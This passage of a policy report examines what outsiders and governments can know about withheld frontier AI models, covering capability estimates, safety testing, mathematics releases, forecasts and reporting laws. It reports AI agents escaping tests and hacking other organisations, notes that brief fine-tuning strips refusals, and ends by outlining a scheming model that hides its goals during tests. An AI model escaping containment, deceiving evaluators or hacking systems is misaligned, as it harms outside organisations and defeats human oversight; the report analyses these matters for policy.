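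Prices are no more reliable a guide to ability. Todd thinks competition from open-source models tends to push prices below what the models are worth to their users. A price cut might mean the company has found a cheaper way to run the model, or that a competitor has launched a better one. A withheld model has no price or revenue of its own, so a company with flat sales could still have made a breakthrough that it used only for research.

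Some internal company figures would be much more informative. Denain suggested that the teams who train models may be watching "compute multipliers", which measure how much less computing power a new method needs for the same result. A sudden jump in these would come before any improvement in a finished model. OpenAI has published one related figure, that its researchers' spending on Codex is doubling every month. Denain found this striking but hard to interpret, because the figure excludes ChatGPT and researchers may have switched from it to Codex.

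Outsiders can make their most useful estimate of the gap by combining release dates with METR's trend. If the lag is one to six months and the doubling time is 89 to 196 days, the withheld model can handle tasks 1.1 to 4.2 times as long as the public one can. METR's figures from early 2026 (at least 1.3 times for the 50% horizon and 2 to 2.7 times for the 80% horizon) fall within this range. Two or three times is a sensible working guess for software tasks at the end of 2026, provided the trend has continued and companies haven't hidden a model that breaks it. METR's tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the guess doesn't apply to mathematics, where outsiders have seen the withheld models' best results but not how often they fail.

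## What scientists and the public can learn from weaker models

The gap between withheld and public models would matter less if scientists could learn about the stronger model by testing the weaker one, but such tests can mislead them. In an invented example, a government considers a model dangerous if it correctly answers at least half the questions on a 200-question test of bioweapons knowledge. A company sells a derivative that answers 70 correctly (35%) and withholds the source model, which would answer 140 (70%).

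Outside scientists test the derivative and report that it is below the threshold. They are right, because its true score is between about 28% and 42%, allowing for chance. But a minister who concludes from their report that no AI model has reached the threshold is wrong, because the withheld model is 20 points above the threshold. With ten times as many questions, the scientists could narrow the derivative's range to between 33% and 37%, but they would know no more about the withheld model it came from.

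A derivative's successes are better evidence of what its source model can do than its failures are. If a derivative can write a working cyberattack, its source very probably can too, unless the company gave the derivative extra training in that skill. But the source may succeed where the derivative fails, so a public model's score is a minimum for the frontier rather than an estimate of it.

How many other findings carry over to the stronger model depends on how the company made the weaker one. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so scientists who measure Fable's ordinary research skills are more or less measuring Mythos's too. But someone who tests Fable on hacking may be testing Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers in Fable's place.

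### Tests before and after safeguards

The hypothetical score of 35% could also come from a model that knew 70% of the answers but refused to respond to half the questions. A jailbreak would raise that model's score, but not the score of a model that knew only 35% of the answers.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies publish two sets of test results. Tests of a version that never refuses would estimate the harm that a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do. Tests of the version on sale would show how well the safeguards work.

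Bowen and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions cover knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that the models almost never refuse them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

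OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on the questions, at 55% and 45%. Knowledge scores alone would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, and refusal rates alone would have grouped o1 with Claude and Gemini despite its higher knowledge score.

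If 60% were the highest acceptable knowledge score, the models' results would call for different policies. OpenAI could sell access to o1 but would have to guard its weights closely. GPT-4o would need better safeguards before OpenAI sold access to it, and the other two might be safe even with their weights published. Bowen and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, not a safety assessment. That is sensible because 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six requests.

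A March 2025 review of what companies had published found detailed results from both stages only in OpenAI's report on o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't say how often that version refused. Google published results only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on. Independent testers mostly had access only to the finished product, although British and American government testers have since received some non-public versions.

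For a withheld model, the results without safeguards matter most. Its likely users are the company's staff and anyone who steals it, and some staff may already use a version that doesn't refuse. A low rate of compliance with harmful requests in the public derivative doesn't show that the withheld model would be safe with either group.

### One family in several sizes

Bowen and colleagues also tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public. These models are a real counterpart to the invented example, particularly since Meta made the two smallest partly by distilling larger ones. Sizes are in billions of parameters, another word for weights.

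| Model | Correct on multiple-choice chemistry | Refused dangerous requests | Refused after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 22% | 74% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 28% | 84% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54% | 80% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66% | 64% | 21% |

The retraining used just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. It removed most of the refusals but changed the chemistry scores by no more than two points. Tests of these models' knowledge therefore still apply after someone removes their safeguards, but their measured refusal rates don't.

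Neither kind of finding carried over well between model sizes. The two smallest models did about as well as someone guessing among the four possible answers to each question. If the maximum allowed score were 60%, the three smaller models would pass and both large ones would fail.

When small models are only guessing on a test, their scores give outsiders almost no information about when larger models will start to succeed. A straight line through the scores of the two smallest models, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts about 33% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 45% for the 70-billion-parameter ones, but they actually scored 54% and 64–66%.

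Refusals, however, fell as the model got larger. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused 80% of the dangerous requests and the 70-billion-parameter version only 46%, so a scientist who tested only the smaller model would have underestimated the larger one's knowledge and overestimated its safeguards. The test covered one developer's model family and 39 requests, with an imperfect automatic grader, and another family might behave differently. It is still enough to show that nobody should assume a derivative's safety results apply to its source.

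Weaker models are more useful for discovering methods of attack. Bowen and colleagues note that techniques developed on open-weight models may also work on closed ones. A university group can therefore find a new kind of jailbreak on a model it runs itself, but only someone with access to the withheld model can test whether it works there.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Outsiders can sometimes study the withheld model's output directly, without using the weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, a model the company had begun training on 28 August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. For the next two weeks, mathematicians had to take the company's word for most of this. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems.

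In one of the papers, OpenAI's model proved a large part of the Riemann hypothesis, a month before Anthropic's model proved all of it. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these points lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that all of those in the strip lie on the line at ½. OpenAI's model proved that none in the strip lies beyond ⅞ or, by symmetry, below ⅛. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver of the strip.

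About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Someone running the check doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof or follow the argument.

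They still need to check that the code proves the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the code also covers a = b = c = 0, where the two sides are equal. Lean accepts the statement as well formed even though it is false and so has no proof.

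A more realistic danger is that the code proves something true but less impressive than the paper's title suggests. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Xena's author saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but in November people still hadn't done them for many of the papers.

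The zeta function result is much easier to check. Its statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's main library, which human experts have reviewed. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, but for a statement this short, outsiders have about as much certainty as is possible in mathematics, even without access to the model.

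Outsiders may lack the equipment to check longer proofs. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check was still sound, but it depended on help from the company whose work was being checked.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for new mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but one mistake can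 invalidate several papers. For instance, the model's solution to a famous problem about equations in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release.

### What a proof leaves open

A list of solved problems looks the same whether the model tried 400 problems or 40,000. After OpenAI announced ten results in August, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. Outsiders had no better information about the number of attempts than this rumour.

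The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, then asked companies to be more open. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, recommends that a company disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. It also recommends that the company say how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

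OpenAI followed some of this advice in October. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That makes the success rate about 9% if all 372 count, or 6% if only the 63% that OpenAI classes as fully solved count. Leech and colleagues note that the company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. These rates may all be accurate, because success depends heavily on which problems a company chooses, but outsiders can't check by testing the model on new problems.

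The cost is just as uncertain. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. If that covers only the successful attempts, and each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result really cost about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. The zeta function proof didn't come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so mathematicians can say little about how the model found the rest.

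Some mathematicians object to companies testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. AGMAI asked companies to stop. The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), accused OpenAI of ignoring this request and called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". OpenAI had already said in its announcement that it has to test internal models on mathematics to build tools for scientists, and that it was working to release this model. AHM has a good point about access, but its denial that the release advances mathematics is harder to accept, because anyone can use a true theorem and other researchers have already built on the zeta function result.

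Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a proof is much easier to check than to find and is usually safe to publish. A design for a biological weapon has neither advantage. Computer security falls between the two, because a company can reveal the flaws its model found once the software's makers have fixed them, as Anthropic planned to do with Mythos Preview.

In every field, the company decides which outputs to show. The 372 problems give a lower bound on the model's mathematical ability, but nobody can tell from them whether the model deceives its testers or would help someone attack a power station.

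### Did hidden models cause the forecasting errors?

Forecasts can be used to check how well people understood AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

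| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
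| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Hidden models could explain part of the error in the short-range forecasts. Todd made the FrontierMath prediction after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025. If the companies were three to six months ahead of their public models at the time, an insider might already have seen a score near or above 32%. Hidden models could explain less of the error in the time-horizon forecast, which was off by about eight months. By METR's estimate, internal models had reached that time horizon in February or March 2026, so an insider would have known only a month or two before April.

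Hidden gaps can't explain the mathematics survey. In December 2024 no company had a hidden model close to being able to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and OpenAI didn't start training the model that solved one until 20 months later. OpenAI said the pace of that model's progress had surprised even its own mathematicians, who had full access to it.

Todd explains the errors in terms of public evidence. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

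Another mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years, but someone who sees the first two-point rise and expects the same rise every six months will predict 10%. Even someone who used the world's best model every day could make this mistake.

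The differences between groups are harder to interpret. Company leaders can see their internal models, which may be why their forecasts were closest. But they also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and anyone who habitually predicted it would have looked accurate in 2026. Superforecasters and most AI experts could see roughly the same public models, so hidden models probably explain little of the difference between those two groups.

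A few outsiders expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, but neither had access to the companies' newest models. Public evidence was therefore enough for some people to expect very fast progress.

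Forecasters also predicted the economy more accurately than the technology. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of the year may even prove too high.

Companies could help test how much access to withheld models improves forecasts. They could ask staff who use these models to predict public benchmark scores a year ahead, ask outside experts the same questions on the same day, and publish both sets of answers when the year is over. If the staff were no more accurate than the outside experts, giving outsiders access to the models would do little to improve year-ahead forecasts, though it could have other benefits.

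## What governments know and what the law makes companies report

Governments can learn about withheld AI models by ordering companies to report on them. California already requires large developers to report on the models they use internally, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU's law may also cover such models, though lawyers disagree about which ones. The US federal government mostly relies on companies to volunteer information.

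| Rules | Do they cover a model the company never releases? | What triggers a duty? | Who receives the report? | Can the authority test or stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Each quarter of internal use; a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | The same, plus registration every two years | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
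| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Sometimes; lawyers dispute the limits | Placing a model on the market or putting it into service; a serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, if the Act covers the model |
| White House Accord | Yes, but only as a promise | Training or deploying a frontier model | The company's own board | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a federal bill) | Partly | A request from the government | Department of Energy | It could test the model but stop only its release |

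### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares it with other frontier AI laws and bills as they stood in January 2026. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A company therefore does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

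Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face separate rules for internal use. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks it has found from internal use.

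A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must state whether the incident arose from internal use of a model. The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they report concerns, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. But California can't test a model or order a company to stop using it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

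New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on internal use are nearly identical to California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report most critical incidents, and the law has no whistleblower protections. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Large developers must also register with the state before doing any of these things and renew every two years. The register could help officials notice a company less well known than OpenAI that trains a powerful model and sells nothing.

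The quarterly summaries are probably the best regular information that any government is entitled to about withheld models, but the companies write them about themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state requires the underlying test data or has a way to check the summaries. A summary could be accurate and still as vague as Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two.

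### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Companies can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

The Act is essentially a product safety law, so its duties mostly begin when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. Kwon and Casper explain how it could still cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. Under Article 3(11), putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use". That provision covers AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them. But under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model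 that staff have connected to the company's code and computers is normally part of such a system.

Recital 97 also contains the main argument against this reading. According to *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, the Act generally doesn't cover purely internal use, provided that the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal uses.

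Whether the rules cover a withheld model therefore depends largely on the word "essential". If the model writes most of the training code for a company's next public model, the Commission has a good argument that the product depends on it. Its argument would be much weaker for a model that only proves theorems. Kwon and Casper's reading also concerns systems that a company uses in the EU, so an American company might avoid the rules by keeping its model in California.

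Even where the Act applies, officials learn less about a withheld model than about a public one. When a company places a model on the market, the Code requires it to submit a detailed report on the model's abilities and test results. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

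The Commission has much stronger powers than California if it decides to use them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A fine that size would be a threat even to a company that never planned to sell the model in Europe and so would not be deterred by losing access to that market.

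The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit also has a lot of other work. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights (quoted in Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

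### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI because AI agents at both companies escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies.

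*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its first requests had gone to leading AI providers around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether companies test models in environments the models can't break out of.

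Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can punish anyone for what happened. The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews's reporting of both sides' arguments about whether the Act covers an agent that escapes from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market.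 Hugging Face has customers in that market. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes good sense as policy but is less convincing as law. A company puts a system into service by supplying it for use, but this company was trying to keep its agent contained. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers reach when a company is still testing a model.

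The Commission has a better argument if staff were already using the model for other work. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face hack. If OpenAI's researchers relied on that model in their daily work, the company may have put it into service before the test began.

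OpenAI might then turn to the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). Kwon and Casper think it is meant for cases such as models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception. On their reading, it shouldn't protect a company that uses AI to speed up product development. Pistillo, who has tested arguments for and against covering internal deployment, pays particular attention to the exemption's complexity. Researchers at an AI company often use the same model for scientific research and product development on the same day.

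The Commission could also avoid most of this dispute by investigating the models the companies sell. It told Soares that the developer of an advanced model must assess and reduce the model's serious risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If an agent escaped while a company was developing a model it later released, officials could ask whether the company had assessed that risk properly. This wouldn't help with a model the company never sells.

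A duty to report also achieves little if companies ignore it. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped from a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The Commission evidently thinks that companies must report at least some escapes during testing. The May incident and the July hack of Hugging Face both happened before the AI Office could enforce the rules, though the duties had been in effect since August 2025.

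### What the US government sees

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest federal arrangement. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page document sets out four layers of control:

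1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevents unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

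The accord covers withheld models because it applies during training. But the reports go to the board, and no layer requires the company to tell the government anything. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke it would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would face no legal penalty.

Federal officials also learn about models by testing them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Public information about this testing comes mostly from the companies, which have reported some of the testers' findings on the companies' safeguards. These accounts don't make clear what result would lead the government to object to a release, or whether testers see models that a company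 has no plans to sell.

In 2026, the government intervened over GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a dedicated AI law. In principle, it could use export controls against a withheld model too, if officials knew about it. Most AI companies would struggle to continue their research if none of their foreign staff could use their best model.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can also demand documents from companies. In October it sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Investigators can learn a great deal from such documents, but usually months after the events.

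A more ambitious bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, not just a summary. The bill would also ban companies that don't comply from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the bill's rules for years without facing this ban if it used its model only internally.

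Some lawmakers also want developers to build a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a dangerous model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The developer would operate the switch, so it would be of limited use to officials who don't know the model is running. The White House (2026) has put forward a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July.

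### One model inside its company for six months

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. The laws don't clearly separate research from use, their checks on models are too infrequent for how quickly the models change, and officials depend on companies to learn which models exist.

Suppose an American company with offices in California, New York and Dublin finishes training a model on 1 February 2027 and never releases it. At first 30 researchers try it. By April, 2,000 employees are using it, and it writes most of the code for training its successor. Engineers retrain it a little every night on the company's own data. On 10 May one copy breaks into a German firm's server, though nobody is hurt. On 31 July the company replaces the model.

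In February the company is clearly testing the model. By April the model is doing valuable work, but the work is research, and the company is still improving the model. California and New York require a review before the company uses it "extensively", but neither law defines the word. The company could decide that extensive use began with the first 500 employees, or when the model started to change training code without human review, or that it never began. In the EU, the same uncertainty affects whether the Act covers the model at all. The company could say that its staff in Dublin were testing the model the whole time, while the Commission could argue that it went into service in the spring.

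The nightly retraining creates the second gap. If each night makes the model 0.5% better at some dangerous task, no single change looks important. After 90 nights it is 57% better, and by the end of July it is almost two and a half times as good as it was in February. The American laws leave companies to decide when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when a company has reason to believe its earlier safety case no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools, but the company also decides whether that condition is met.

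Quarterly reports limit how out of date officials can be, at least if the company writes them honestly. The limit is quite loose, because at METR's current doubling time, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by roughly 60% in the three months between reports.

Over the six months, California and New York would each receive two confidential summaries. New York would also have the company on its register, which lists developers but not their models. If the break-in counts as a critical safety incident, which is far from certain when nobody has been hurt, the company would have to report it to New York by 13 May and to California by 25 May. It would also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU if the Act covers the model. The federal government might hear from the company or from California, whose officials may pass reports on. The public would have the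 company's general safety framework but no information about this model, unless the German firm announced that it had been hacked.

Kwon and Casper call the third gap circular. An authority needs to know how much computing power a company used and what its model does in order to decide whether the law applies, but it can't demand those facts until it has decided. They add that internal models produce none of the signals that come from customers, researchers and journalists. That second claim seems somewhat too strong, because mathematical proofs, leaks and hacks have all revealed withheld models in 2026. But a company chooses when to announce a proof, and regulators shouldn't have to rely on hacks to learn about withheld models.

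Lawmakers could close much of the first gap by no longer distinguishing between research and use. A law could require a company to give notice within a week of finishing pretraining that used more than a set amount of computing power, and again when more than, say, 100 employees or any automated research system starts using the model. Companies would argue over what counts as the end of pretraining, but that is easier to check from computer logs than whether somebody's work was research.

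### Telling officials early

Regulators in other dangerous industries get information before a product goes on sale. Kwon and Casper give the examples of nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies, which send trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during the trials. Officials who see normal operations can compare a strange event with them and know what led up to an accident, which they couldn't do with accident reports alone.

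Advance notice also gives officials time to act before a model is released. Suppose a company discovers that its internal model can find serious flaws in the software of 1,200 water plants, and engineers can repair 100 plants a week. If the company tells the government 13 weeks before release, engineers can repair every plant in time. With one week's notice, 1,100 plants would still be vulnerable on release day. Anthropic tried to provide this kind of time with Project Glasswing, but the company chose who took part.

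Passing a law takes far longer than making a repair. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei notes that Congress can need several years to act. He also describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Officials who hear about a model at the last moment have little choice but to stop everything or do nothing, but if they follow its progress for months, they can at least prepare an order that addresses the actual danger.

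The US government's order against Fable and Mythos is weak evidence for early briefings, even though it looks like an example of stopping everything. Outsiders don't know how much the officials behind the order already knew. Testers in one department may understand a model well, but another department may act without consulting them.

Early briefings can mislead officials too. If a company is their only source, it can choose the tests, explain away bad results and suggest the remedy that suits it best. This is another reason to let officials question independent evaluators as well as executives.

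Sharing reports more widely also makes leaks more likely. California's law lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. That helps a warning reach people who can act on it, but any of them could leak it. Governments have a poor record of keeping secrets, as the leak of access to xAI's models showed. The danger depends greatly on what the company hands over. A competitor might learn from a leaked summary where to direct its research, but leaked weights would give it the model itself. The Department of Energy could obtain weights under the federal bill, so it would have to guard them as well as the company does. Testing the model on the company's own machines would avoid making another copy.

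A government might also misuse what it learns. Amodei warns in his essay that powerful AI could help a government seize or entrench power, such as by running an army of drones that would obey unlawful orders, or by working out intimate details of people's lives from public information. Officials who learn in secret about a model with such abilities might demand it for themselves. They could also keep the software flaws the model finds for spying instead of having them fixed, or use what they learn to punish a company that has displeased the president.

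These dangers are a good reason not to give one agency all the information in private, but they don't justify telling governments nothing. Most of the benefit of early notice comes from knowing roughly what a model can do and how well the company controls it. A law could require companies to give that information to government technical staff and a legislative committee at the same time, so that neither could easily bury or exploit it. Companies could keep the weights and training methods to themselves.

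### Amodei's principles and the Manchester Compact

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on AI that builds AI, so that full recursive self-improvement never begins, and control how fast the frontier advances. These principles go well beyond the state laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and, in early 2026, Illinois, which mainly require transparency.

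In his June essay, Amodei proposes that every model above a certain amount of computing power undergo an outside assessment of its risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tester could be a government agency, as with aircraft, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these four areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their weights and promptly report safety incidents.

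The June proposal has the same weakness as the federal bill if "deployment" means release. In the invented case above, the government could have learned about the model from the mandatory test but might have had no power to stop the company from using it. The November principles are better suited to withheld models. An embedded evaluator could have seen the model in February, and the waiting period Amodei proposed as a speed limit would have kept it out of AI research until at least early April.

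Governments learn little from reports made to other governments. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but neither country would learn from it what the other's withheld models can do.

The UK wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

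For withheld models, the disclosure and independent checks matter most. If the final text applies from training onwards, governments could use it to press companies about models they haven't released. If it applies only to products, it would add little to what companies already publish in system cards. The G20 works by consensus and can't impose fines, so each country would still need its own law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated the international principles should come before a British AI bill. Any British duty to report on unreleased models is therefore probably some way off.

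## Harm a withheld model can do before outsiders know of it

Governments have more need for early reports because a model can harm people before its release. When Stix and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether harm could come only after release, they relied mostly on hypothetical scenarios. By October 2026 there were also many real cases in which AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems while a company was still training or testing the agents.

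### Two ways a sealed model could do harm

In the first scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, a company unknowingly uses a "scheming" model for AI research. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The harm could build up in four steps:

1. Training gives the model an unintended goal, and the model hides it during tests.
2. The company lets the model work on its research code, or has it replace some of the staff who check models for safety.
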